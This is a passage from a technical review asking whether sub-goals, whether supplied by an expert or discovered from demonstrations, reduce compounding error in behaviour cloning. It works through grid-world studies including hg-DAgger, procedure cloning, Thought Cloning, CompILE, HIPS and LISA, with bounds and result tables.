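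The low-level policy must also be able to carry out the new choice. In the kitchen experiments, returning the arm to its home position and trying again raised success from 7.6% to only 12.9%. Wagh and colleagues also tried running a skill eight times and keeping the best attempt. This raised success from 35% to 100% from a normal starting scene, but none of the attempts succeeded from the scenes left by earlier skills. Retrying can help when a policy fails by chance, but repeated attempts from a state it cannot handle are likely to fail in the same way.

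### A controller that steers back to the recorded path

Another remedy doesn't wait for the next sub-goal. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, train the upper policy to output small feedback controllers instead of bare actions. Each one has the form

$$u=\bar u+\bar K(x-\bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ is the state the expert was in, $\bar u$ is the expert's action, and $\bar K$ sets how strongly to correct a deviation. In the expert's state, the controller outputs the expert's action. Anywhere nearby, it adds a correction that brings the agent back towards the recorded path.

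Suppose a deviation grows by 20% at each step if nothing corrects it. A clone that replays the expert's actions from a starting point 0.01 off the path will be about 0.38 away after twenty steps. With $\bar K=-0.7$, each step instead multiplies the deviation by $1.2-0.7=0.5$, so it almost disappears after twenty steps.

The upper policy outputs a sequence of these controllers, runs them for a fixed number of steps, then chooses another. Block and colleagues assume that the controllers make small deviations shrink exponentially, at least near the recorded path. If each sequence is long enough, the agent is close to the path again by the time the upper policy makes its next choice. This is an approximate version of the hand-off condition. Their theorem also requires that a slight change in the upper policy's observations only slightly changes the probabilities it gives to different controllers.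 Under these conditions, the probability that the learner differs noticeably from the expert at a given time grows at most linearly with the number of choices.

The proof of exponential error growth in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* depends on recordings that don't show how strongly to respond to a deviation. Block and colleagues include this missing number, $\bar K$, in the training data. Calculating it requires knowing how the system behaves near the recorded path, for example from a simulator. Some robots have something similar built in, since their motors automatically correct small errors when software commands a position. On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, a clone that also predicted the corrections did better with one demonstration than one that predicted only the raw commands did with ten.

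A grid world has no small deviations of this kind, but a low-level rule could do something similar by walking the agent back to the nearest cell on the demonstrated route and then letting the clone continue. The rule would need a map, so like the quadrotor's controller, it would work because it contains information about the environment that the demonstrations don't. This makes the comparison with plain BC somewhat unequal.

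### Are near goals easier to learn than far ones?

Park and colleagues give a different reason for using sub-goals. Their agent learns from recordings of mixed quality by estimating a *value function*, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect on the way to a given goal from a given state. It then favours actions that lead to higher values. When the goal is far away, one step in the wrong direction reduces the total reward only slightly, because the agent can reverse it at the next step. Good and bad actions therefore differ little in value, and errors in the estimates can easily hide the difference.

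They show this with an agent on a line whose goal is $T$ steps to the right. Each step costs 1, so the true value of a state is minus its distance from the goal. The learned values contain random noise whose standard deviation is $\sigma$ times that distance. A flat policy compares the cell to its left with the cell to its right. Their true values always differ by 2, but the noise in each is about $\sigma T$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of moving the wrong way is

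$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1}}\right)$$

A hierarchical policy first compares the points $k$ steps to either side. The noise is still large, but the true values now differ by $2k$. The low-level policy then compares adjacent cells for a goal only $k$ steps away, where the noise is small. The probability of a wrong move is at most

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{(T/k)^2+1}}\right)+\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\sigma\sqrt{k^2+1}}\right)$$

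With $T=100$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the flat policy moves the wrong way 44% of the time, only slightly better than chance. With sub-goals $k=10$ steps away, the hierarchical policy moves the wrong way at most 16% of the time. This upper bound rises to 39% when $k$ is 2 or 50, because the comparison at one of the two levels is still hard.

In the example, the noise in each cell is independent. A smooth network tends to make similar errors in adjacent cells, and these partly cancel when the policy compares those cells, so the real advantage may be smaller. Still, Park and colleagues found a difference in image-based mazes where they knew the correct moves. In unfamiliar mazes with goals at least 50 steps away, their hierarchical policy chose the correct move 59.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a flat policy. Over goals at all distances, the figures were 68.0% and 60.3%.

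BC has no value function, so noise in one cannot explain any benefit BC gets from sub-goals. The expert's action is an equally clear label whether the goal is near or far. Park and colleagues found that sub-goals sometimes helped cloning too. When the simulated ant knew its exact position, hierarchical cloning reached the goal in 63.9% of attempts on one large-maze dataset, against 20.2% for flat cloning. The two were about equal in medium mazes. When the ant worked from camera images, hierarchical cloning did worse, at 35.1% against 71.4% on one dataset.

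Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, offer an explanation that could also apply to cloning. They tested the noise argument by training a flat policy with value estimates for nearby sub-goals. On a large ant maze, this raised success from 16% to 55%, but the full hierarchical method achieved 90%, so less noisy estimates accounted for only about half the gain. They suggest that the rest comes from the data, because a policy trained on nearby goals sees better examples. When an agent wanders, its recorded action is often a good step towards where it was shortly afterwards but a poor step towards where it eventually ended up.

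If they are right, this benefit should largely disappear with an expert who always takes the shortest route, because each action is then a good step towards every later state in the demonstration. The benefit should be larger with human demonstrators who hesitate or take detours.

Zhou and Kao then trained a flat policy to imitate what a low-level policy would do given a good sub-goal. Across 20 datasets, the flat policy matched or beat the methods they compared it with, including the hierarchical one. Some of the advantage of sub-goals therefore seems to come from how they organise training, and the finished policy may not need two levels to keep that advantage.

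### The cost of longer sub-goals

Since $H_{HI}=T/H_{LO}$, the containment bound can also be written as

$$T\,H_{LO}\,\varepsilon_{LO}+\frac{T^2\,\varepsilon_{HI}}{H_{LO}}$$

Longer sub-goals increase the first term and decrease the second. With $T=100$ and both error rates at 0.001, the bound is 2.5 for sub-goals of 5 steps, 2 for sub-goals of 10 and 5.2 for sub-goals of 50.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Flow to Control*, find a similar trade-off for a system that clones its low-level skills and trains its upper level by reinforcement learning on recorded data. They divide the gap between the best possible policy and the learned one into three parts:

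- The *primitive error* arises because the learned skills differ from the ones that produced the recordings.
- The *high-level error*, which they call offline error, arises because the upper level has limited data from which to learn which skill to choose.
- The *representation error* is what remains even with perfect skills and perfect choices, because no sequence of the available skills reproduces the best policy.

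The containment bound has counterparts for the first two but assumes that the third is zero. In the four-room building, an agent whose sub-goals included "east" and "charger" but not "south" could never follow the expert's route, however many recordings it was trained on.

In the bounds from Ajay and colleagues, a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$, and each skill lasts $c$ steps. The weight on the high-level error is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma^c)$, and the weight on the other two parts is proportional to $c(c+1)/(1-\gamma^c)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, going from one-step to ten-step skills divides the first weight by about 9.6 and multiplies the second by about 5.8. The errors themselves may also change with $c$. Ajay and colleagues note that longer skills are harder to learn, and they used ten steps for most of their experiments.

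Using skills of a fixed length always shortens the upper level's task, but when sub-goals end at doors, the shortening depends on the layout. Cipollone and colleagues work out when describing a task by rooms can shorten its *effective horizon*, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the original task. They require the room-level description never to underestimate what the agent can achieve, so if the quickest exit from any room takes $m$ steps, the room-level discount factor must be at least $\gamma^m$. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $m=7$, the effective horizon could fall from 20 decisions to about 3.3. But because the limit depends on the fastest exit from any entrance, one entrance from which the agent can leave the room in a single step rules out any reduction.

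The reward must also be sparse for sub-goals to shorten the effective horizon. If the agent earns a full point at every step, the room-level task needs the same discount factor as the original. A policy that copies the expert well earns a point at nearly every step if it is scored on whether its actions match the expert's. Under that score, dividing the building into rooms doesn't shorten the effective horizon, however large the rooms are. A score that gives one point for reaching the charger can allow a shorter horizon.

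## Do sub-goals supplied by the expert reduce error in grid worlds?

Containment, shared skills and the other mechanisms depend on conditions that only an experiment can check. In 2018, Le and colleagues directly compared flat and hierarchical learners in mazes where an expert names every sub-goal. The hierarchical learners did better, but they also learned from sub-goal labels that the flat learners never received. Later grid-world experiments suggest that such labels account for much of the advantage.

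### Sixteen rooms and walls of lava

Each maze has sixteen rooms, arranged four by four on a 17-by-17 grid. The walls are lava, and stepping into one gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. A program builds each maze by opening doors at random until a path connects the start to the target and the shortest such path meets a minimum length. This minimum is 45 steps in the paper's main text but 40 in its appendix. The agent has 100 steps to reach the target.

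Le and colleagues generated 1,000 mazes for training and another 1,000 for testing, so the learner had never seen the test layouts. The expert was a dynamic-programming routine that computed the best move in every cell. The learner received a small overhead picture of the maze showing the lava, the target, the agent and the cells it had visited.

This trail makes the hand-off condition hard to meet exactly. After a detour, the agent may enter the next room through the right door and stand in the same cell as the expert, but the picture will contain a trail that appeared in no demonstration.

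The meta-controller and the five sub-policies, one for each direction and one for the target, were small convolutional networks of similar design. After every training episode, the researchers tested the learners on unseen mazes and recorded the success rate over the last 100 test episodes. They repeated the experiment five times.

Both h-BC and an interactive method called hg-DAgger beat the flat learners. hg-DAgger had the highest success rate throughout and approached 100% in fewer than 1,000 episodes. The paper plots curves for h-BC and flat BC but gives no numbers, so its text shows that h-BC did better than flat BC but not by how much.

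### Asking the expert only where the agent fails

hg-DAgger, short for hierarchically guided DAgger, starts from a policy trained by h-BC and improves it in rounds. Each round works like this:

1. The agent attempts a new maze, choosing its own sub-goals and moves until the episode ends.
2. The expert checks whether the agent reached the target. If it did, the expert provides no labels.
3. If the agent failed, the expert names the right sub-goal for every state where the meta-controller made a choice. These labels go into the meta-controller's data.
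4. The expert then goes through the agent's sub-goals in order and stops at the first wrong choice. For each correct choice, the expert checks whether the sub-policy achieved the sub-goal.
5. If a sub-policy failed, the expert labels every state on that stretch with the right move, adds the labels to that sub-policy's data, and stops.
6. The programmer retrains the meta-controller and the sub-policies on the enlarged data.

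Stopping after the first failure saves effort on later moves, which happened in places that a better policy might never visit. Suppose an agent in the four-room building reaches the north-east room, correctly chooses "south", wanders for the full ten moves, and then chooses two more sub-goals before the episode ends. The expert checks the episode (one unit of effort), names four sub-goals (four units), checks "east" and "south" (two units) and labels ten moves (ten units), for a total of 17. Flat DAgger would require 41 units for a failed 40-step episode, one for the check and 40 for the labels.

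Le and colleagues derive a general limit on this effort. They assume that each learner chooses from a finite set of policies that includes the expert's and uses the *halving algorithm*. This algorithm keeps every policy that has so far agreed with the expert and takes the action that the majority of them choose. Each mistake therefore eliminates at least half of the remaining policies, so a learner that starts with $|\Pi|$ policies makes at most $\log_2|\Pi|$ mistakes.

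This also limits the number of failed episodes. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of possible meta-controllers, $\Pi_{LO}$ for the set of possible sub-policies and $|G|$ for the number of sub-goals, there are at most

$$\log_2|\mathcal{M}|+|G|\,\log_2|\Pi_{LO}|$$

After each failure, the expert may have to name up to $H_{HI}$ sub-goals, check up to $H_{HI}$ of them and label up to $H_{LO}$ moves. For flat DAgger, the expert has to label up to $H_{HI}H_{LO}$ moves. If each label and each check costs one unit, and we leave out the check at the end of every episode (which both methods need), the ratio of the two limits is at most

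$$\frac{2H_{HI}+H_{LO}}{H_{HI}\,H_{LO}}$$

Le and colleagues simplify this to a ratio proportional to $(H_{HI}+H_{LO})/(H_{HI}H_{LO})$ and conclude that the saving can be as large as a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ when the two levels have equal horizons. But the constants matter at realistic sizes. For a 100-step task divided into ten sub-goals of ten moves, $\sqrt{T}$ suggests a tenfold saving, or a ratio of 10%, but the full ratio is 30%. For twelve sub-goals of five moves, roughly the figures for the maze, it is 48%. Both limits are worst cases, so the actual saving could be larger or smaller.

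The theorem concerns the expert's labelling effort and does not bound compounding error. It also doesn't predict a higher success rate for hg-DAgger than for the flat learner, because both have the same limit on failed episodes if the expert uses every sub-goal. hg-DAgger saves labelling effort only because it needs fewer labels after each failure.

In the experiment, hg-DAgger did greatly reduce labelling effort, needing only a fraction of the move labels that flat DAgger used. The expert supplied most of these early in training, then mainly supplied sub-goal labels once the sub-policies had learned to cross rooms.

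### What could have produced the gain?

Containment can explain only part of the higher success rate, because an agent that has stepped into lava cannot recover, even with a new sub-goal. On a 17-by-17 grid with walls one cell thick, each room is three cells by three. In a room with two doors, 27 moves differ from the expert's (three in each of nine cells), and ten of these lead directly into lava.

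Suppose a policy makes a random wrong move 1% of the time on a 50-move route. If it never recovers from a mistake, it succeeds in about 61% of episodes. If it repairs every mistake that doesn't end in lava, without losing time, it succeeds in about 83%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a policy can succeed in close to 100% of episodes only if it hardly ever steps into lava. hg-DAgger must therefore have made fewer mistakes as well as recovering from some of them.

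hg-DAgger's lead over flat DAgger, the other interactive method, also suggests that sub-goals made the task easier to learn, at least within the number of episodes that Le and colleagues ran. Flat DAgger already receives labels on the states that its own mistakes lead to. If a lack of such labels were the only problem with flat policies, hg-DAgger would have had little room to improve on flat DAgger.

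New layouts also make the results harder to interpret, because they mix environment shift with policy-induced shift. The expert could label any cell, so the researchers could have separated the two by measuring each learner's accuracy on the states the expert visits and on the states the learner itself visits, but the paper reports only success rates and labelling effort.

The most serious objection is that the hierarchical learners received supervision that the flat ones did not. A flat learner gets 50 labelled moves from a 50-move demonstration through ten rooms. h-BC gets the same 50, plus ten sub-goal labels, a label on each state for whether the sub-goal is complete, and a record of which sub-goal each move served. A program could infer most of this from the recording, which shows the door the expert left by, but flat BC treats each state–action pair separately, so it never uses what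 happened a few steps later. The hierarchical learner also had six policy networks, and the paper describes no flat learner of the same total size.

Another experiment in the same mazes suggests that the expert's sub-goal labels mattered. Le and colleagues tried h-DQN, a hierarchical method that learns both levels by trial and error, and it never earned a reward. Even when they executed the first half of the best route for it, its success rate levelled off at 30%. They also built a hybrid in which the sub-policies learned by trial and error but the meta-controller learned from the expert's labels. The hybrid quickly overtook h-DQN, even though it had no head start. Both methods had two levels and the same network design, so the two-level structure cannot explain the difference. This is indirect evidence about cloning, because a cloned policy doesn't have to discover the target by exploring.

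### Copying a search instead of following sub-goals

If the benefit comes from intermediate labels, they should also help a policy that replans before every move and never commits to a sub-goal. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained such a policy in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*.

Their expert finds its way through a maze by breadth-first search, which spreads out cell by cell until it connects the agent to the goal and then traces the route back. BC records only the move that results. *Procedure cloning* also records a snapshot of the search after each stage, showing which cells the search has visited, the move associated with each, and how much of the route it has traced back. A network then learns to predict each snapshot from the previous one. For a state $s$, snapshots $x_0,\dots,x_L$ and an action $a$, the model is

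$$p(a,x\mid s)=p(a\mid x_L)\,\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}p(x_\ell\mid x_{\ell-1})\;p(x_0\mid s)$$

In a new maze, the network generates its own snapshots until the traced route reaches the agent's cell, and the agent makes the move shown there. The calculation then restarts from the agent's new position. Because each plan lasts only one move, there are no hand-offs, and a meta-controller's shorter decision horizon cannot explain any benefit.

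Yang and colleagues used mazes 16 or 32 cells across, with long, winding corridors. They trained each learner on one expert route per maze in 5 to 40 mazes, then tested it from random starting cells in ten new mazes. They report 100% success for procedure cloning on unseen layouts and 0% for behaviour cloning, which never reached the goal in the larger mazes.

BC failed here mostly because of environment shift. With enough recordings, it succeeded nearly every time on the training mazes, even from random starting cells, so its mistakes were not compounding in familiar layouts. A flat learner can therefore fail completely in new mazes without much compounding error. Environment shift may also explain part of the gap that Le and colleagues found.

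The most informative comparison is with a version of BC that received the same snapshots as procedure cloning but learned to predict them only as a side task, so its choice of move did not depend on the predictions. This helped in the smaller mazes but not in the larger ones. So extra labels are not enough by themselves, and it matters whether the policy uses its predictions of them to choose a move. A policy with sub-goals does, because the predicted sub-goal determines which sub-policy acts.

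Yang and colleagues also tested a value iteration network, which has a built-in planning calculation but receives no intermediate labels. It too failed to generalise, though they point out that its inventors had trained it on far more data (5,000 mazes with seven routes each).

The snapshots are only partly analogous to sub-goals. Each one covers the whole map, and the last contains a complete route to the goal, so these labels are much more informative than a sub-goal such as "go east". Procedure cloning also does far more computation per move than BC, which the researchers list as a drawback. It may need both the labels and the extra computation to work.

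Errors can also compound in procedure cloning, but within its calculation. The network predicts each snapshot from its own previous prediction, so a wrong cell in an early snapshot can corrupt later ones. This noticeably reduced the accuracy of the final move when Yang and colleagues trained on five of the 16-by-16 mazes, but the effect was negligible with ten.

Procedure cloning still did much better than the BC variants in a harder test, where the training mazes had winding corridors and the test mazes had either solid blocks or no inner walls. It also earned the highest rewards in arcade games on a 10-by-10 grid. In these games, the network first predicted an image of the game fifteen steps ahead, then worked backwards from it to the next move. The image resembles a sub-goal, but the network predicted a new one before every move. The expert had planned in a predictable version of each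 game, while some tests used versions that repeated the previous action 10% of the time.

### Thoughts as sub-goals

*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) used labels that are closer to sub-goals. Its agent has to follow written instructions, such as "put a key next to the blue ball", in a grid world called BabyAI. The experiments used BabyAI's hardest level, which has nine rooms, locked doors and randomly placed objects. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it and cannot see through walls or closed doors.

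BabyAI includes a hand-written program that solves every task. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal plan at each step into a short sentence, such as "open red door to explore", and recorded a million episodes of these "thoughts" along with the actions. They occasionally inserted random thoughts and actions to imitate the noise in human data.

One part of the agent, the Thought Generator, learns to write the next thought. The other, the Action Generator, learns to choose an action given that thought. If $m$ is the instruction, $o_{\le t}$ the observations so far, $h_t$ the thought at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action, training minimises

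$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\alpha\ln\pi_u(h_t\mid m,o_{\le t},h_{<t})-\ln\pi_l(a_t\mid m,o_{\le t},h_t)\Big]$$

with $\alpha=2$. This is the same sum of two cloning losses as in h-BC, except that the upper part makes a new choice at every step. Hu and Clune call the design "bi-level", but it has no termination rule and no slower upper level. It therefore separates the effect of sub-goal labels from the effect of committing to a sub-goal for several moves.

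They ran each version five times and tested it in unseen environments.

| Learner | Parameters | Recorded episodes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BC | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% |
| BC, more data | 20.6 million | 2 million | 91.4% |
| BC, larger network | 83.9 million | 1 million | 91.9% |
| BC, larger network and more data | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning design, no thought labels | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5% |
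| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million, with thoughts | 96.2% |

These are the controls that the maze study lacked. Giving BC a network four times as large and twice as many recordings reduced its failure rate only from 8.8% to 7.3%, whereas Thought Cloning reduced it to 3.8%. Without the thought labels, nearly the same two-part design did much worse than plain BC. That version had to learn its own internal messages while learning to act, and its results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 12.4 percentage points), which suggests that it was hard to train. This design therefore needs the labels, but two levels might still help in a design that trains more easily.

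### Longer tasks and wrong thoughts

Hu and Clune also tested the agents on tasks that were rare in the training data. The average training task took the solver 84 steps, while the longest test tasks took more than 425. Separately, they varied the complexity of the instruction, for example by adding objects to find or requiring actions in a certain order. Thought Cloning beat BC at every level of difficulty, and its lead grew as the tasks became less like the training data.

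The lead grows with task length, as one would expect if thoughts keep errors from spreading. But the longer tasks were also less familiar, so better generalisation could produce the same pattern. The paper plots success rates without separating the two effects.

To locate the remaining errors, Hu and Clune also gave the Action Generator the solver's thoughts instead of the agent's own. It then performed almost perfectly, even on the hardest tasks, so most of the agent's failures came from choosing the wrong thing to do next. In terms of the containment bound, the upper-level error $\varepsilon_{HI}$ mattered much more than the low-level error $\varepsilon_{LO}$.

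The thoughts also created a new way for errors to spread. In an early version, the Action Generator always received the correct recorded thought during training. In tests it used the agent's own thoughts, and the agent often got stuck on a wrong one. One agent decided at step 53 to pick up a blue box and kept trying until the episode reached its limit at step 2,880. It had never trained with a wrong thought, so it hadn't learned to abandon one. The same kind of feedback makes the car keep braking because it has just braked.

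Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the recorded thoughts with the agent's own during training. Switching all at once produced nonsense such as "pickup door door". Like DAgger, this method exposes the learner to its own mistakes. Because the agent still trains on recorded states, the recording already contains the right thought and action, and the expert doesn't need to provide new labels. But the agent also gets no practice in states that only its wrong moves would reach.

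### Written sub-goals in four and six rooms

Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Hierarchical Guidance using Language*, also found that the upper level limited performance, this time in a system that follows each sub-goal for several moves. Their agent has to find a key, unlock a room and reach the exit in a grid world with four or six rooms. The positions of the agent, keys and goal change in every episode, as do the door colours.

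The upper level takes the grid as input and generates an instruction such as "pick up the blue key". It learns from demonstrations labelled with instructions. The lower level then has ten steps to carry out the instruction before the upper level generates another. Prakash and colleagues trained the lower level by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each completed sub-goal, so only the upper level is trained by behaviour cloning.

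| Demonstrations | Success, four rooms | Human corrections per episode, four rooms | Success, six rooms | Human corrections per episode, six rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30% | 5.9 | 15% | 7.7 |
| 100 | 55% | 4.85 | 30% | 6.1 |
| 500 | 90% | 1.05 | 75% | 3.85 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.5 | 90% | 1.26 |

The success rates are for the agent acting alone. In separate runs, a person watched and replaced wrong instructions, and the table shows how many corrections the agent needed to finish the task. The agent could finish once its instructions were right, so the low level was competent enough and most failures came from bad sub-goals. Each number is an average over 50 runs, so small differences mean little. At a true success rate of 90%, the standard error is about four percentage points.

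The hierarchical agent failed more often in six rooms than in four with every amount of data, but the study cannot show whether a flat clone would have done worse. Its main comparison is with flat reinforcement learning, which solved 70% of the four-room tasks and 53% of the six-room tasks with frequent rewards, and 30% and 15% with a reward only at the exit. The hierarchical agent used fewer training steps (three million instead of four million), but unlike the flat agents, it had demonstrations, which could account for some or all of its advantage.

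### One network or two?

A single network could also write a sub-goal and then choose an action, much as a language model writes its reasoning before it answers. Stanford CS 224R's 2026 lecture on hierarchy lists extra supervision as one reason a hierarchy may help, but notes that a single network can benefit from the same supervision. The single network may be too slow for a robot that has to act fifty times a second, since it would write a sub-goal before every action. The slides report "No conclusive empirical comparison (yet)" of the two designs.

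The closest grid-world test of splitting the policy in two is Hu and Clune's comparison of Thought Cloning with *Think Before You Act*, an earlier method in which a single policy alternates between writing language and acting. On the same BabyAI level, Thought Cloning solved 96.2% of tasks and *Think Before You Act* solved 85.2%. Plain BC solved 91.2%, more than *Think Before You Act*, even though it had no language labels and a smaller network. Thought Cloning and *Think Before You Act* differ in architecture and training as well as in the number of networks, so the gap between them is weak evidence that the split helps.

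A controlled comparison would be easy to run in mazes. Both designs would have the same sub-goal labels and number of parameters, but one would keep each sub-goal until the agent completed it, while the other would write a new one before every move. Replacing the lava with ordinary walls in half of the mazes would show how much of any difference came from containment.

A non-exhaustive literature search found no grid-world study from 2025 or 2026 that compares flat cloning with hierarchical cloning that uses sub-goals from an expert. The closest recent work is *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), which compares flat and hierarchical versions of goal-conditioned cloning, where the policy receives a target as input. In its tasks, the strongest cloning method combined a hierarchy with a learned representation of states, and outperformed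 both a flat policy with the same kind of representation and a hierarchy without one.

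## Do sub-goals discovered from the demonstrations reduce error in grid worlds?

When a program discovers the sub-goals, flat and hierarchical learners can train on the same demonstrations, so the hierarchy gets no extra supervision from an expert's sub-goal labels. But the learners may still differ in size, tuning effort, or the information they receive at test time, and these differences complicate several of the grid-world comparisons.

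### Learning where to cut

CompILE, the latent-variable model that Kipf and colleagues built, has to learn where each segment of a recording ends and which sub-policy could have produced it. A hard cut gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so during training the model spreads each cut over several steps:

1. A recurrent network reads the states and actions and gives each step a probability of being the place where the first segment ends.
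2. The program uses these probabilities to calculate how likely each step is to belong to the segment.
3. The network summarises the segment as a code, which in the basic version is one of a small number of categories. Each category has its own sub-policy.
4. That sub-policy predicts the recorded actions from the recorded states. Each step counts towards the loss in proportion to its probability of belonging to the segment.
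5. The program fades out this part of the recording and repeats the process on the rest, up to a maximum number of segments.

If $b_i$ is the step just after segment $i$ ends, step $t$ belongs to that segment with probability

$$P\left(\max_{j<i} b_j\ \le\ t\ <\ b_i\right)$$

In the four-room building, the agent enters the north-east room on its seventh move. Suppose the network assigns a 70% probability to the second segment starting at move 8 and 30% to it starting at move 9. Then 30% of the loss on move 8 trains the first sub-policy and 70% trains the second. If the second sub-policy predicts that move better, training raises the probability that the second segment starts at move 8.

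After training, the program splits each demonstration into segments with hard boundaries. Kipf and colleagues also trained a termination rule that uses only past steps, because an agent cannot see future steps while it is acting.

### Trained on three tasks, tested on five

The grid is ten cells by ten, with walls and six objects, and the agent has to visit or pick up certain objects in order. A shortest-path program generated demonstrations of three tasks in a row. Training took 50,000 updates on batches of 256, but the paper doesn't report how many distinct demonstrations were used or how many times the grid experiment was repeated. The tests used 1,024 new layouts, with either three or five tasks.

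The baseline is a version of CompILE with a single segment, rather than plain BC. It encodes the whole demonstration in one larger code of 32 continuous numbers. Neither model receives the list of tasks. Each reads a complete demonstration of the test episode, converts it into codes and tries to reproduce it.

On pick-up tasks, CompILE placed the cuts between segments reliably and reproduced the actions almost perfectly, with only a slight drop on sequences of five tasks. The baseline failed completely on the longer sequences. On visit tasks, CompILE also often handled sequences of five, but it sometimes did worse when it had to act in the grid. An agent can walk over one object on its way to another, which makes it harder to tell when a visit is complete.

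Errors can't compound in the reproduction scores, because the program supplies the expert's state at each step, whatever the model predicts. The baseline's failure on these scores therefore shows that a single code learned from three-task recordings describes five-task recordings badly. Errors could compound only in the trials where the agent acted for itself, and those trials also used new layouts. CompILE also had some advantage, because Kipf and colleagues set the number of segments to match the number of tasks.

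The CompILE paper also reports five runs on a simulated arm that touches coloured targets. It omits reproduction scores for this task because a fair test would have required a way for the cloned policy to recover from small errors, which dividing the recordings into segments had evidently not provided. Segmentation was also less reliable on this task. The model located 62.0% of the cuts exactly with the correct limit of three segments, and 29.8% with a limit of five.

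In a separate experiment, Kipf and colleagues kept the sub-policies and termination rule from the grid and used reinforcement learning to train a new upper policy that could call any of ten sub-policies or take a primitive action. The agent also learned to complete five tasks, although the demonstrations had contained only three. When the reward came only at the end, it was the only agent that learned the pick-up tasks. When a reward followed every task, an agent that used only primitive actions learned in fewer episodes. The sub-policies therefore helped mainly with finding a rare reward, a problem that BC does not have.

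### Sub-goals for a search

Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin (2023), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning with Vector Quantized Models*, look for later states that make the expert's actions easy to predict. A network called the detector starts at the beginning of a recording and chooses one of the next ten states (fifty in one puzzle) as the sub-goal. A low-level policy then predicts the actions up to that point, with the sub-goal as an extra input. If the detector moves from state $s_m$ to sub-goal $s_n$, its reward is

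$$\sum_{i=m}^{n-1}\ln\pi(a_i\mid s_i,s_n)-\alpha$$

The detector then continues from $s_n$. The penalty $\alpha$, usually 0.1, discourages unnecessary sub-goals. Raising the predicted probability of one action from 90% to 100% adds about 0.105 to the sum, just enough to justify an extra sub-goal. The detector learns by reinforcement learning from the recordings alone, without interacting with the puzzle.

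Another model learns to propose sub-goals in new states. It compresses each pair of consecutive sub-goals into a vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, a step called *vector quantisation*. The model can then use each entry to generate a candidate sub-goal from the current state. The list has 64 entries for most puzzles, so the program considers at most 64 candidates at a time.

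The complete method, HIPS, searches through sequences of these candidates before it acts. It simulates the low-level policy to check whether each sub-goal is reachable, and carries out a plan once it finds one that solves the puzzle. Kujanpää and colleagues ran HIPS ten times and each baseline at least three times, on new instances of four puzzles:

- In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto targets in a ten-by-ten grid (10,240 expert recordings).
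- In the sliding-tile puzzle, it puts numbered tiles in order on a five-by-five board (5,000 recordings).
- In Box-World, it uses coloured keys to open matching locks (22,000 recordings).
- In the travelling salesman puzzle, it visits 25 cities on a 25-by-25 grid and returns to the start (no limit on recordings).

We can compare HIPS with a search over single moves guided by the flat BC policy to separate the effect of sub-goals from the effect of search. Both searches in this table use the puzzle's exact rules and can expand up to 1,000 nodes, or points in the search tree.

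| Puzzle | BC alone | BC with search over moves | HIPS, with search over sub-goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 18.7% | 91.1% | 96.4% |
| Sliding tiles | 82.5% | 0% | 92.6% |
| Box-World | 41.1% | 94.0% | 99.6% |
| Travelling salesman | 28.8% | 0% | 100% |

In Sokoban and Box-World, most of the improvement over BC comes from search. Sub-goals mainly make the search shorter. After 100 expansions in Sokoban, HIPS had solved 88.5% of the puzzles, while the search over moves had solved only 1.8%. This comparison exaggerates the saving in computation, because expanding one HIPS node means generating up to 64 sub-goals and simulating the moves towards them. In the other two puzzles, the search over moves made too little progress to finish within the limit, although BC alone solved most of the sliding-tile puzzles.

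In the travelling salesman puzzle, search also affected the number of steps. The demonstrations took 336.5 steps on average, while HIPS took 305.9, 213.0 or 168.2, depending on which of three search algorithms it used.

The source of the sub-goals also mattered less than one might expect. When Kujanpää and colleagues replaced the detector's choices with every fourth or fifth state, HIPS did about as well in three of the puzzle types if it could search for as long as it needed. The detector helped more when the search was short. It also helped in Box-World when HIPS had to learn the rules from 100 random recordings. HIPS then solved 55.7% of the puzzles with the detector and 20.1% without it, compared with 99.6% and 99.1% when it had the exact rules.

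These results do not show that sub-goals limit the damage from errors after they happen. A wrong push in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable whatever sub-goals follow, but a search can reject the push before the agent makes it. Kujanpää and colleagues did not test HIPS without search, so it is unclear how well the cloned hierarchy would do by itself.

The travelling salesman demonstrations suggest one benefit of sub-goals that wouldn't require search. The expert visits the cities in random order, so it may move in several directions from the same state. A flat policy can keep switching between target cities, while a policy with a sub-goal can stick to one.

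### Skills from whole instructions

*LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) offers a more direct comparison, because its hierarchy acts without search and has about as many parameters as the flat policy. It uses BabyAI, the grid world from the Thought Cloning experiments. Each demonstration comes with one written instruction for the whole task, such as going to a box and a purple door, then to a grey door. Both learners receive this instruction but no labels for its separate parts.

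LISA's upper network takes the instruction and the observations so far and outputs a vector, which the program replaces with the nearest of 20 or 50 learned codes. The lower network chooses the next ten moves from the code and its recent observations, without receiving the instruction, so the code must encode whatever part of the instruction matters for those moves. After those ten moves, the upper network selects a code again. Both networks train together on the BC loss, plus a term that keeps the upper network's vectors close to the codes.

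The flat baseline is a two-layer transformer, while LISA has two networks with one layer each. The baseline can use the whole episode so far, but LISA's lower network can use only the last ten steps. Garg and colleagues trained each learner three times and tested it on 100 instructions per level, mostly in new layouts. About three-quarters of the instructions were new to learners trained on 1,000 demonstrations, and about half were new to those trained on 100,000.

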